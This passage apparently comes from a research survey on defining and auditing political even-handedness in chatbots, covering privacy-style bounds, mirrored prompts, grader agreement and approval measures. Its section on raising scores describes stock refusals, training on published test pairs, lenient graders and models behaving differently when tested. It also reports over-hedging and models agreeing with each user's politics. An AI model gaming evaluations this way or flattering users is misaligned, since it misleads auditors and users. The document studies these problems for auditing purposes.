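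The approval definition is the only one that includes a "maximum." Equally bad answers can satisfy asker invariance and mirror symmetry, but they wouldn't receive maximum approval if a better answer were available. Approval also works for the default answer, which matters because most users never ask for one side's case. The tester doesn't need to invent a mirrored request of equal difficulty, which Anthropic's Paired Prompts requires, or hide that a machine wrote the text.

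In exchange, the tester gives up the comparison with what believers themselves would write. People may approve of a bland summary of their position that none of them would have written. They may also approve for different reasons. Liberals might like an answer's conclusion, for example, while conservatives like its tone. Approval also partly reflects what people think of AI. If conservatives trusted chatbots less and marked every answer down by 0.05, the formula would favour answers that lean slightly toward conservatives to compensate.

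Besides approval, the 2026 study asked about fairness, bias and whether the answer included the reader's view. The last of these is close to Stray's original criterion. The ratings rose and fell together, but they weren't identical. People rated the balanced answer at most 2% lower on fairness than the one that took their own side. This suggests that partisans don't find balance unfair, but it could equally mean that they see little unfairness in a one-sided answer when it is on their side.

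Stray and colleagues argue for equal approval partly by drawing on work on conflict mediation, in which the purpose of neutrality is to keep the trust of both sides. They think one source that everyone trusts is better than separate sources for hostile camps. They also cite Mill, who wanted people to meet opposing views in their most persuasive form. Critics of formal equality object that treating a powerful group and a powerless one alike preserves the existing order. Stray and colleagues reply that equal approval already gives a small group as much weight as a large one, and that the two sides often disagree about which of them has the power.

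The harder objection is that people can approve of an answer that isn't accurate. Stray and colleagues expect people to mark down misleading arguments from the other side, which would push the best answer toward accuracy. That may well happen when both sides know the facts. It is less likely when one side sincerely believes something false, such as that vaccines cause autism, because an accurate answer would lose that side's approval and a misleading one could keep it. The 20 issues in PARETO can't settle this, because the researchers chose issues about values and left the effect on factual accuracy to future work.

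## What can be measured, and how precisely

A government agency that buys a chatbot, or a journalist who tests one, can usually only send it questions and read the answers. With that access, a tester can show that the chatbot treats two groups of users differently, but can rarely show that it treats them alike.

### A lower limit on ε

To test the privacy bound, someone asks the same question many times as a progressive and many times as a conservative, and a judge guesses from each answer who asked. Suppose the judge labels 60% of the answers to progressives "progressive", but only 40% of the answers to conservatives. The ratio of these rates is 1.5, as in the earlier minimum-wage example, so ε must be at least ln 1.5, or about 0.41. A better judge might find a larger ratio, so the true ε could be higher.

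These percentages come from a sample, so the tester also has to allow for chance. Privacy researchers, who call this kind of test an audit, mostly use Clopper-Pearson intervals, which give a range of plausible values for a rate without relying on approximations. Let $p_{\text{low}}$ be the lowest plausible rate for progressives and $q_{\text{high}}$ the highest plausible rate for conservatives. Then

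$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{p_{\text{low}}-\delta}{q_{\text{high}}}$$

With 1,000 answers per side, of which the judge labels 600 and 400 "progressive", the two limits are 56.9% and 43.1%. If δ is zero, the tester can be 95% confident that ε is at least 0.28. The same percentages prove more in a larger sample:

| Answers per side | ε is at least (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.28 |
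| 10,000 | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | 0.39 |

A test with 100 answers per side would therefore prove nothing about ε, even though the judge's guesses look clearly better than chance. The bound applies to each question separately, so a test with 1,000 answers per side for each of 150 topics needs 300,000 answers.

The calculation is valid only if the tester chooses the judge's rule before looking at the answers. If a chatbot ignores the asker's politics completely and a tester tries 100 unrelated yes-or-no labels on the same 2,000 answers, there is about a 40% chance that at least one label will seem to prove an ε above zero. According to *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026), fixing the rule in advance solves this problem but can give a loose bound if the rule is poor. A better method is to choose the rule using one batch of answers and test it on a fresh batch.

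Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* that many published audits choose and evaluate the rule on the same data. In their experiments, using fresh data often made the estimates three to ten times weaker. The alternative to using fresh data is to widen the intervals to allow for every rule tried. With 100 labels, widening them would reduce the provable ε in the minimum-wage example from 0.28 to about 0.18.

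### Why a low result is not a certificate

If the judge labels exactly half of each side's answers "progressive", the lower limit on ε is zero. With 1,000 answers per side, the tester can conclude that the ε for this judge's labels is at most about 0.14. But this upper limit applies only to this judge, and the privacy bound has to hold for every judge.

Arcolezi and Gambs (2023), in *Revealing the True Cost of Locally Differentially Private Protocols*, measured how much a judge can miss. They audited eight methods of randomising people's data, each with a theoretical ε of 2, by guessing a person's true value from the randomised one. The measured ε was close to 2 for a general form of randomised response, but as low as half that for some of the other methods and about a quarter for one. Arcolezi and Gambs knew exactly how each method worked, unlike someone testing a commercial chatbot. Their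 audit also exposed a bug in a published software package, because the measured ε was higher than the theory allowed. Since an audit gives only a lower limit on ε, it can disprove a privacy guarantee but can't confirm one.

Modi and colleagues found an even larger gap. They added a filter to private training that removes suspicious examples. The provable upper limit on ε stayed the same, but existing audits measured values close to zero. Either the filtered training is more private than the theory shows or the audits are too weak, and we can't tell which from the measurements alone. The same uncertainty applies when a chatbot scores near zero on a neutrality test.

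An auditor of private training typically plants an unusual example in the data, trains models with and without it, and checks whether the models can be told apart. Measuring a publisher's influence on a chatbot this way would require training versions of the model with and without the publisher's archive, which normally only the developer can do.

### Rare answers

The chatbot in the earlier example opens one in 1,000 answers to conservatives with "As a fellow conservative" and never does so with progressives, so its ε is infinite. A tester who collects 1,000 answers per side has a 37% chance of never seeing the phrase.

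One occurrence on one side and none on the other gives an infinite estimate of ε, but *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) explains that this result isn't statistically significant, since a few more trials could produce an occurrence on the other side. To prove any ε above zero at 95% confidence, the tester would need nine occurrences against none, which would take about 9,000 answers per side. Even then, the provable ε would be only 0.11. Modi and colleagues show that the problem doesn't disappear in larger samples. Eleven occurrences against one give an estimated ε of 2.4 but don't prove that ε is above zero, however many answers the tester has read.

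Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, prove that no finite number of questions can verify the strict version of the bound, in which δ is zero. Their argument works roughly as follows. Two chatbots both use a certain phrase in one of every million answers to conservatives. The first uses it equally often with progressives, so its ε is zero. The second uses it in only one of every trillion answers to progressives, so its ε is at least ln 1,000,000, or 13.8. Nobody could reliably tell these chatbots apart without reading hundreds of thousands of answers. However many answers a tester reads, the phrase could be too rare for the test to detect the difference.

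*On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* (Gorla, Jalouzot and colleagues, 2022) extends this result to local differential privacy, which more closely matches a chatbot and its user. Without further assumptions, no method can estimate ε to a guaranteed precision, however long the tester keeps sampling. This is true even when there are only two possible outputs, so a tester who sorts answers under coarse labels also needs to know that no label is extremely rare.

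A developer could supply that information, but it might be wrong. Gorla and colleagues discuss a similar case in which a provider states a value of ε and claims that the output probabilities vary smoothly. If the measurements contradict the stated ε, the provider lied about ε, the smoothness or both. If the measurements agree with it, the provider may have been honest or may have lied about the smoothness.

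Allowing a small δ makes testing possible, but Gilbert and McMillan show that the tester may need around $1/\delta^2$ answers to each version of a question, which is a million if δ is 0.001. The number of answers needed also grows with the number of distinct outputs, so the tester has to compare labels rather than full texts.

"Property Testing for Differential Privacy" concludes that if someone can check a privacy guarantee efficiently, someone can also break it efficiently. The number of answers needed to verify the bound is also enough to identify the asker's side whenever a system fails it. This is a problem for privacy, because a good guarantee should withstand an attacker with a lot of data. It matters less for neutrality, since a difference that takes a million answers to detect will rarely affect any one reader. But a test with 10,000 answers will probably miss a phrase that appears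 in one conversation in 100,000, and a service with 10 million political conversations will still produce that phrase about 100 times.

Blatant differences cause the opposite problem, but it is minor. If a model always gives conservatives one answer and progressives another, a tester with 1,000 answers per side can prove only that ε is at least 5.6, and with 10,000 per side, at least 7.9. A neutrality tester hardly needs the exact figure, because an ε of 5.6 already allows a judge to be right 99.6% of the time.

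### Indistinguishable to whom?

A stronger set of judges can find a difference that a weaker one misses. Suppose that, for each side, half of a chatbot's answers put job losses first and half end with a question. The two features always occur together in answers to conservatives and never occur together in answers to progressives. A judge who checks only one feature has an advantage of 0, but a judge who checks both can always tell which side an answer was given to.

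Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, built a definition around this dependence on the judges. They were interested in programs that predict the probability of an event, such as whether a patient will survive for five years. Nobody can observe one patient's probability, only whether the patient survives. They therefore ask whether a judge can distinguish real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random with the program's probabilities. For a chosen set of judges $\mathcal{A}$, the program passes if every judge $A$ in the set satisfies

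$$\left|\Pr[A(i,o^*)=1]-\Pr[A(i,\tilde{o})=1]\right|\le\varepsilon$$

Here $i$ is a person's record, $o^*$ is the real outcome and $\tilde{o}$ is the simulated one. This ε limits the judge's advantage rather than a ratio.

If half the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no judge in the set can tell from the records which are which, a program that gives everyone a 50% chance of survival passes the test. It would fail if the set included a judge who could read the records well enough to tell.

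*Outcome Indistinguishability* also describes four levels of access, using the example of a medical board that audits the program. They fit a chatbot audit quite well:

| Access | The medical board | An auditor of a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| None | Sees patients' records and outcomes | Reads labels or summaries of past answers |
| Samples | Also sees the program's predictions for those patients | Reads logs of real questions and answers |
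| Queries | Can run the program on any patient | Can send any prompt |
| Code | Can inspect the program itself | Can inspect the model and its system prompt |

Dwork, Kim and colleagues prove, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, that a program may need to be far more complex to satisfy judges who can query it than to satisfy judges who see only samples. A program can therefore pass an audit of its past predictions but fail one in which the auditors choose the cases. The researchers present this as a scientific reason to let auditors query the risk-prediction programs that courts use.

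With query access to a chatbot, an auditor can send the same question twice and change only the stated politics. In real logs, progressives and conservatives ask different questions in different words, so an auditor can't easily tell what caused any difference in the answers. The US contract clause on automated assessments provides for query access. With an open-weight model, an auditor can also calculate the exact probability of a particular phrase instead of waiting for it to appear.

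*Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) defines a convincing copy of a language model relative to a particular collection of prompts, a maximum number of questions, a limit on computing power and a set of judges. A precise claim of political neutrality needs the same details. Without them, "no reader could tell" might mean that 20 people each read one answer, or that a program trained on 100,000 answers still did no better than chance.

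Stricter judges can also penalize harmless differences. Anthropic notes that a grader who compared only the length of two essays would miss persuasive language on one side. But a grader who required words like "although" to appear in the same position in both essays would fail almost every model.

### What a tester can change

For counterfactual fairness, a tester can directly measure the effect of a label such as "I'm a conservative", but not what the same person would have written with the opposite politics. The label's effect also needs to be compared with the effect of ordinary rewording. In *Compared to What?*, paraphrasing changed a model's medical answers almost as often as swapping the patient's gender did (14.1% against 14.9%). The paper recommends using paraphrases that change about as much of the text as the swap does, and counting only the swap's effect beyond that of the paraphrases.

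When the researchers reanalysed an earlier study of medical advice in this way, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, fewer than the six or so expected by chance at the usual 5% level. But using the same method, they still found a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

In Törnberg and Schimmel's political experiment, the prompt that introduced the user as a university researcher served as a baseline. A prompt with no introduction is a less certain baseline, because models may guess who is asking.

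*Compared to What?* also found that comparing the model's probabilities detects differences much better than counting changed answers. If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the most likely answer is still "yes", so a count of changed answers misses the shift. Someone testing a chatbot that returns only text has to estimate these probabilities by asking the same question many times.

The step from the person to the message is much harder to check. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) explains that a randomised trial can in theory reveal the average effect of a cause, but not what would have happened to each individual.

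Suppose researchers could assign people's politics at random and found that 60% of progressives and 40% of conservatives wrote messages that led a chatbot to favour a higher minimum wage. The share of people who would have received the other kind of answer with the opposite politics could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. It would be 100% if everyone who got a favourable answer as a progressive would have got an unfavourable one as a conservative, and everyone else the reverse. A larger trial wouldn't narrow this range, because both extremes produce the same percentages. In reality, nobody can assign people's politics, so testers have even less information.

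*Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) proves that ordinary data can't determine the measures behind counterfactual fairness, even if researchers know which factors influence which others. They would also need the equations that link those factors. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) therefore calculates a range of possible values, which generally widens as researchers assume less. Researchers testing a chatbot might honestly report a precise figure for the label and a wide range for everything else about the asker.

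### How far graders agree

Tests of mirror symmetry don't require a causal model, but they do require a grader to score the answers. Anthropic measured how often graders agreed on whether a pair of answers was even-handed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94% of pairs and with GPT-5 on 92%, while human graders in a similar evaluation agreed 85% of the time.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because most pairs pass. If two graders each passed 90% of pairs at random, they would agree 82% of the time. Agreement of 92% is a little over halfway from that 82% to perfect agreement. If the human graders also passed about 90% of pairs, their 85% agreement was barely better than chance.

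Disagreement between graders can also add more uncertainty than the limited number of prompts. If 95% of 1,350 pairs pass, the margin of error from sampling is about 1.2 percentage points. But two graders who disagree on 8% of pairs could give the same model scores up to 8 points apart. That is more than the 3-point gap Anthropic reported between Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%). Anthropic also warns that results may vary between runs somewhat more than its confidence intervals indicate.

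Across the six models Anthropic tested, the even-handedness scores from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as graders had a correlation of 0.86. With so few models, one outlier can strongly affect the correlation, and Llama 4 scored far below the rest. The comparison with GPT-5 also used only 250 prompts, and Anthropic could not set exactly the same passing threshold for both graders because they produce their scores in different ways.

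Graders disagreed much more in Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*. They had four models rate the neutrality of each encyclopedia's articles about 1,394 politicians, on a five-point scale from strongly biased against the politician to strongly biased in favour. Claude rated 25% of the articles neutral, and DeepSeek 86.9%. All four models gave the same rating to only 24% of articles, though their ratings were within one point of each other on 88%.

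Despite this, all four graders found Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia, including Grok, the model that wrote it. Graders may therefore be more reliable for comparing two systems than for deciding whether one system is neutral enough. Under a rule that 80% of a chatbot's answers must be neutral, the same chatbot could pass or fail depending on the grader.

It is less clear whether a grader's own politics distort its scores. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models political questionnaires and had them label the bias of 1,063 news articles. A model's position on the questionnaires did not significantly predict its errors. But 96.3% of the models were in the same quadrant of the Political Compass, a questionnaire with an economic and a social scale, so the study had few right-leaning graders to compare with the others. Graders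 that share a lean can also agree with one another and still be wrong.

Political differences are easier to see among people. In PARETO, liberals approved of GPT's default answers more than conservatives did. A 70% liberal panel would have rated those answers at 0.68, and a 70% conservative panel would have rated the same answers at 0.64. Low agreement between human graders may therefore reflect real political disagreement as well as carelessness, and averaging their scores hides that disagreement.

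The precision of tests with human judges, including the ideological Turing test, also depends on the number of texts. If 1,000 believers each make one guess and half are right, the margin of error on the advantage is about ±0.06. But if they all read the same ten essays, the tester learns a lot about those essays and much less about the next one the model writes.

### Single answers and whole conversations

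Anthropic's test and the Washington Post's both score one answer at a time, so they can miss a small tilt that builds up over a conversation. In the earlier example, randomised response has an ε of 0.1 on every turn. A tester with 1,000 single answers per side can't prove any difference, but with 1,000 twenty-turn conversations per side, the best judge is right about 59% of the time, which proves an ε of at least 0.24 for the whole conversation.

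The conversations contain twenty times as many answers, so part of the improvement comes from having more data. If the tester collected the same number of answers one at a time, they would prove an ε of 0.07 per answer, but they would have to guess how the effect builds up over a conversation. A test of whole conversations measures that buildup.

Long conversations are harder to compare fairly. If both askers follow a fixed script, their later messages may make no sense as replies to what the chatbot said. If a second model plays the askers and replies naturally, the two conversations soon cover different points, and some of the difference comes from the simulated users rather than the chatbot. A practical compromise is to let the conversations develop freely, end both with the same question, and have the judge compare only the answers to it. In Khetan and Khetan's role-plays, models committed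 themselves more firmly than in direct questioning, so such tests are worth running even when single answers look balanced.

| Definition | Data needed | What a result proves | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy bound on the asker's politics | Many answers per side to each question, usually 1,000 or more | ε is at least a certain size, never that it is small | Weak judges and rare answers |
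| Privacy bound on training data | Models trained with and without a contributor's material | The contributor's influence is at least a certain size | Poorly chosen test examples |
| Counterfactual fairness | Paired prompts, paraphrases and a causal model of the asker | The effect of the changed words; anything more depends on the causal model | Assumptions about what the person would have written |
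| Mirror symmetry | Opposite requests and a grader with a scoring guide | Whether that grader scores those pairs equally | The grader's standards and the choice of pairs |
| Ideological Turing test | Texts by the model and by believers, with believers as judges | Whether those judges can tell those texts apart or accept them | Too few texts and inattentive judges |
| Maximum equal approval | Ratings of several answers by people on each side | Which of the tested answers comes closest | Who takes part, and better answers that nobody tested |

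## How each score can be raised without even-handedness

A chatbot can do well on a precise test and still favour one side. A vendor may arrange this deliberately, for instance by choosing easy judges. It can also happen unintentionally, when a developer trains a model to raise a score and the easiest way to raise it has little to do with even-handedness. Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, connect this to Goodhart's law, arguing that models exploit quirks in their training data once a single score becomes the only target. Most of the shortcuts are the same whether or not anyone intends them, and so are most of the checks that expose them.

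### Refusals and stock replies

The easiest way to satisfy asker invariance is to answer every political question with the same sentence, such as "I don't discuss politics." Progressive and conservative askers get identical answers, so ε is exactly 0 and no judge can beat chance. A vendor could do this with a filter, without changing the model.

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) compares eight ways of approximating neutrality. In its table, refusal passes on safety, clarity and fairness but fails on utility and user agency. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, although Dai and Xiao later wrote of "100% safety scores". Refusal can also do harm, for example if it keeps members of a minority from learning their rights.

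Avoidance, where the chatbot says something related without answering, is harder to spot. In Fisher and colleagues' example, a user asks what share of the budget should go to schools, and the chatbot replies that K-12 education serves students aged 5 to 18. Fisher and colleagues count avoidance as satisfying utility, which seems generous. Avoidance doesn't guarantee neutrality either, since stating the current share of the budget may look like endorsing it.

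Models also hedge when nobody is trying to game a test. Fisher and colleagues asked models about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, questions they thought needed no hedging. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, answered 8% of these questions directly and avoided 17%. GPT-4o answered 65% directly.

Refusing only some of the time improves one measure but not the other. Take the chatbot that puts job losses first in 60% of its answers to conservatives and 40% of its answers to progressives. If it replaces a random half of all its answers with a stock reply, those figures fall to 30% and 20%. The judge's advantage halves, from 0.20 to 0.10, but the ratio is still 1.5, so ε stays at 0.41. A vendor who reports the advantage can therefore improve it simply by refusing more often. (The ε that a tester can prove from 1,000 answers per side does fall, from 0.28 to about 0.18.)

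Testers can make the problem worse by leaving refusals out of the count. *Poli-Bias* (2026) gave models pairs of legally equivalent scenarios involving different countries. Two Qwen3.5 models rejected the premise for only one country in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs, respectively. Both looked substantially more even-handed once the researchers excluded pairs with refusals or rejections. Testers should count refusals as answers.

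The privacy bound compares answers only with each other, so a separate requirement has to specify how good they must be. A tester could require, for instance, that experts rate the answers to both sides as useful. How the two requirements combine also matters. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, trained a model with a reward that multiplies points for balance by points for helpfulness:

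| Answer | Balance | Helpfulness | Multiplied | If added instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced and helpful | 4 | 3 | 12 | 7 |
| Balanced but sits on the fence | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Heavily slanted but helpful | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Balanced but useless | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

With addition, a useless answer would earn as much as a helpful but slanted one. With multiplication it earns nothing.

### Practising for the mirrored requests

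Anthropic published its paired prompts so that other developers could reproduce and improve the test, but anyone can also train on them. Close copies are easy to produce too. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), an openly described experiment on making models more even-handed, generated 3,240 new pairs from the test's own categories and task types. Such training may well improve a model in general, but a high score on the published pairs is weak evidence of that. Outsiders need to write new pairs and keep them private until the test. If a model scores 99% on the published pairs and 90% on 300 comparable new ones, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

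A model can also match the features a grader checks while still using slanted wording. Suppose two essays on a $15 minimum wage are the same length, cite the same number of studies and include one caveat each. In the essay for the increase, economists "find" that pay goes up, and in the essay against it, critics "claim" that jobs disappear. A grader who looks only at depth and evidence would pass the pair.

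Phan and colleagues measure such differences with a test called sentiment consistency. A grading model compares answers about 50 pairs of left-coded and right-coded subjects, checking for 38 techniques, including doubting verbs, scare quotes and burying a point mid-paragraph. GPT-5.5 scored 90% on Anthropic's public pairs but 38% on sentiment consistency. In one example, it listed ten kinds of harm done by Christianity but declined to make "a blanket attack" on Islam and offered narrower criticisms instead.

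The 38% probably overstates the bias, because some of the pairs match subjects that aren't close equivalents, such as systemic racism and rugged individualism, or the supermarket Whole Foods and the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel. Fair answers about such different subjects needn't have the same tone.

Phan and colleagues score helpfulness as well as sentiment consistency because a model can do better on either measure alone without being even-handed. Hedging everything raises sentiment consistency, and going along with every request raises helpfulness. Claude 3 Opus, an older and more cautious model, scored 49% for sentiment consistency and 24% for helpfulness, while OpenAI's o3 scored 35% and 87%.

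Results also depend heavily on how the tester words the request. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 71% for sentiment consistency when the prompt began "Argue that" and 18% when it began "Tell me how", so a vendor who chose the wording could report either figure. Charged wording sometimes exposes bias that calm wording hides. Adding "Don't hold back!" to the "Tell me how" prompt lowered GPT-5.5's score from 39% to 27% but raised Grok's from 18% to 40%. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Chatterjee (2026) likewise found that instruction phrasing, language and answer format strongly influenced the political positions of eight models across 300 test configurations. A tester should use several wordings and report each result. Testers can also replace party names with labels such as "Party A", a check from *Polistemics* (2026). If a difference in treatment then disappears, the party's identity probably caused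 it.

The choice of topics also affects the score. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models argue for and against positions on 14 topics in 16 languages. Their grader passed 85.5% of pairs overall but only 60% to 75% of those on gender, immigration and climate change. Dropping these three topics would raise the overall score to roughly 90%.

Changing the grader can raise the score even more. When three models graded the same 2,419 pairs, Gemini 3 Flash passed 85.9% and GPT-5.4 mini passed 97.2%. The third, Cohere's Command A, passed its own answers 12.9 percentage points more often than the other two graders did. Training against one known grader could also teach a model to exploit that grader's errors, such as the leniency that Anthropic found in GPT-5 toward replies that don't engage with the request.

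To check that their model hadn't just learned to score well with one judge, Phan and colleagues trained it with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge and also tested it with others. Its sentiment consistency was 57% according to Gemini, 62% according to GPT-5.5 and 45% according to DeepSeek V4 Pro. It beat the frontier models they tested under every judge, so its lead didn't depend on Gemini's scoring. But Gemini also wrote the left-leaning and right-leaning examples that marked the two ends of the training scale. If one example had been more extreme than the other, the model would have learned a skewed midpoint.

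### Slogans and easy judges

A model can pass a short ideological Turing test by repeating slogans. A supporter of a $15 minimum wage who reads "Nobody who works full time should live in poverty" has no reason to suspect the author, although the sentence explains almost nothing about the policy. Follow-up questions are harder to answer this way. The judge could ask why the figure should be $15 and not $20, or whether the minimum should be the same in a rural county as in Seattle. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* makes the same point about Turing's original test, in which judges can "drill down on perceived weaknesses".

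Raising objections may also reveal that a model is playing a caricature. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025), counter-arguments made small models playing political characters hold to their ideology more firmly and produce more extreme content. A model posing as a supporter of the wage rise might therefore sound typical at first but become fanatical when challenged. Real believers can harden under challenge too, so they should face the same objections as the model.

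A vendor can raise the score even more easily by choosing undemanding judges than by training the model. Suppose supporters who know the wage debate well have an advantage of 0.40 at spotting the chatbot, and casual supporters have none. A panel with one expert for every three casual supporters has an average advantage of 0.10. With 200 guesses, the margin of error is about ±0.14, so the vendor could truthfully report that the judges did not do significantly better than chance.

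A tester can prevent this by using expert believers and reporting their results separately. The judges should also read some deliberately poor imitations, because if they can't spot those, their failure to spot the chatbot proves very little.

### Choosing the sides

Maximum equal approval depends on who counts as a side. Suppose an answer that favours raising the minimum wage wins approval from 80% of people who want $15, 78% of people who want a smaller rise and 30% of people who want no rise. If the vendor treats the first two groups as the two sides, the gap is 2 points and the answer looks almost perfectly neutral. If the sides are the first and third groups, the gap is 50 points. The vendor could also combine everyone who opposes $15 into one side. If four-fifths of them want a smaller rise, their average approval is 68%, which hides most of the opposition.

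Stray accepts that choosing the groups is perhaps the hardest part of the definition, and thinks a study may only be able to handle three to five. A vendor should therefore fix the groups before seeing any ratings, and critics should be able to rerun the analysis with different groups.

The result also depends on which answers are tested. In the 2026 approval study, the balanced answer won on most issues. Without it, Claude's default answer would have won on the average scores, despite a 6-point gap in favour of liberals. The tester can check for this by letting people from each side submit their own answers.

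Stray also concedes that an attacker could make a fringe position look far more popular than it is, perhaps by planting material in the training data. This would work if the AI system itself estimates which positions are common enough to count. The attacker has a strong incentive because equal approval gives every recognised side the same weight, so a view held by 1% of people would gain as much influence as one held by half the country. Limiting each contributor's influence on the model wouldn't stop a campaign that used thousands of accounts. A better check is to use surveys of representative samples to decide which positions count, since planted text can't directly change the survey results.

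Vendors can exploit similar choices in the other definitions. With private training, a vendor could advertise the small ε that covers a single article, so a buyer should ask for the much larger ε that covers all of a publisher's articles. With counterfactual fairness, a vendor can pick a causal model that makes its system look fair, so it should also report results under models that critics supply.

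### Better scores from ordinary training

A bias score can improve without the answers getting better, even when nobody is trying to cheat. Some of the clearest evidence comes from *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, in which Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave models a question with one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning news article. They counted a fact as slanted if including it could sway readers, compared with what the other articles reported. They then trained two small, older models to prefer answers with less of this slant.

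| Model | Slanted facts, as a share of the answer | Neutral facts from the articles that the answer included |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7.9% → 2.6% | 44.7% → 22.8% |
| Qwen2 7B | 10.0% → 2.4% | 54.0% → 20.6% |

The bias score improved by two-thirds or more, but Llama's answers lost about half their neutral information and Qwen's about three-fifths. Lai and colleagues call this "say less, say neutral". They also report that, in most cases, the answers included a larger share of each side's slanted facts. This is hard to reconcile with the answers being shorter and such facts making up a lower proportion of them, so the loss of neutral information is the firmer result.

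Phan and colleagues found a similar trade-off in Claude Opus 4.7 when they added the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses on its public website. Sentiment consistency rose from 39% to 51%, which would look like a clear improvement on its own, but helpfulness fell from 64% to 52%.

Neither study followed real users over time. To show that a chatbot has become more even-handed in use, a developer would have to compare its answers to real questions before and after the change, using the same graders and scoring usefulness separately. A system may also behave differently when it detects a test.

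A model can do poorly on fresh pairs either because the vendor gamed the test or because it trained the model too narrowly. The vendor's records are better evidence of which happened, particularly if they show that it tried several graders and published only the most favourable score. US agencies can already request a vendor's bias evaluations and methods, so they could ask for these records too.

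Dai and Xiao recommend training toward several conflicting measures at once, because a shortcut that raises one tends to lower another. Results from Phan and colleagues support this. The team trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, on about 1,000 prompts, half aimed at balance and half at helpfulness. Sentiment consistency rose from 21% to 62% and helpfulness from 52% to 95%. The model's score on Anthropic's pairs also rose, from 82% to 98%, even though the training prompts followed quite different templates.

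## What each definition leaves unprotected

A chatbot can satisfy one of these definitions without taking shortcuts and still serve people badly. Four imaginary chatbots that answer questions about a $15 minimum wage show where the gaps are.

- The uniform model gives everyone the case for the increase, even users who request the case against it.
- The agreeing model works out which side the user is on and argues for that side.
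- The advocate model writes an excellent essay for either side on request, but anyone who simply asks about the increase gets the case in favour.
- The two-paragraph model answers every question with one paragraph per side, equally long and equally polished, even when the evidence has settled the matter.

| Definition | Uniform | Agreeing | Advocate | Two-paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asker invariance (ε = 0) | Passes: there is only one answer | Fails: the answer reveals the asker's side | Passes: everyone gets the same default answer | Passes: everyone gets the same two paragraphs |
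| Counterfactual fairness, if the choice of question may affect the answer | Passes: the asker's politics change nothing | Fails: opposite politics would bring the opposite answer | Passes: only the request matters | Passes: only the question matters |
| Mirrored requests | Fails: one side gets no essay | Passes: each user gets a strong essay | Passes: both essays are excellent | Passes: scores are equal, though neither user gets an essay |
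| Ideological Turing test (believers accept the account of their view) | Fails: opponents find no account of theirs | Passes if the believers do the asking | Passes: both sides accept their essay | Passes: each side accepts its paragraph |
| Maximum equal approval | Fails: the answer pleases one side | Depends on who rates which answer | Fails: the default answer pleases one side | Can pass, even on settled facts |

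The table leaves out the privacy bound on training data because whether a model satisfies it depends on how the developer trained the model. Any of the four models could satisfy the bound, including the uniform model if its slant came from thousands of sources that agree.

### The same slant for everyone

The uniform model has an ε of 0, yet its kind of slant may shift public opinion the most. Suppose ten million people ask about the minimum wage, half of them on each side, and a one-sided answer wins over 1% of the people who disagree with it. The uniform model wins over 50,000 people, while the agreeing model wins over nobody because it never presents a case the user disagrees with.

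Asker invariance does make a slant easier to catch. When everyone gets the same answer, a journalist with one account can read what all the other users read. Few users have a reason to complain about a model that agrees with each of them.

### A model that agrees with everyone

The agreeing model does well on mirrored requests because it treats a request for an essay as a sign of the user's politics and complies. Its approval score depends on how the tester collects the ratings. In the PARETO study by Stray and colleagues, each side gave higher approval to the answers GPT wrote for that side than to the balanced ones. If people rated only the answers written for their own side, an agreeing model would beat a balanced one. It fails only when both sides rate the same text, as they did in PARETO.

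In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations with six systems. A scripted user revealed a randomly assigned political identity in small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, GPT took each user's side, Grok did so only for conservatives, and Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone. Claude took a position with 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else, though it didn't shift toward their views. A judge who saw only whether Claude took a position would have an advantage of roughly 0.35 in telling strong conservatives from other users.

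Timoneda writes a system's behaviour as a probability distribution $\pi$ over three things: whether it engages ($e$), what position it takes ($s$) and what it conveys without stating a position ($\tau$). The user makes no difference if, for every political identity $u$ and topic $t$,

$$\pi(e, s, \tau \mid u, t) = \pi(e, s, \tau \mid t)$$

This applies asker invariance to all three at once, so it also covers a refusal that only some users get. Every system failed it on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, because each agreed with the user. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems took the same position with every user.

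### Three passes and a slanted default

The advocate model passes asker invariance, mirrored requests and the ideological Turing test. In the last two, the user specifies a side. Asker invariance covers people who just ask the question, but it requires only that they all get the same reply.

GPT-5.4 partly fit this description in PARETO. Liberals and conservatives liked the answers written for their own side about equally, but liberals liked the default answers more than conservatives did. A vendor could truthfully report three good results for such a model even though most users would still get the slanted answer.

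### Two paragraphs on a settled question

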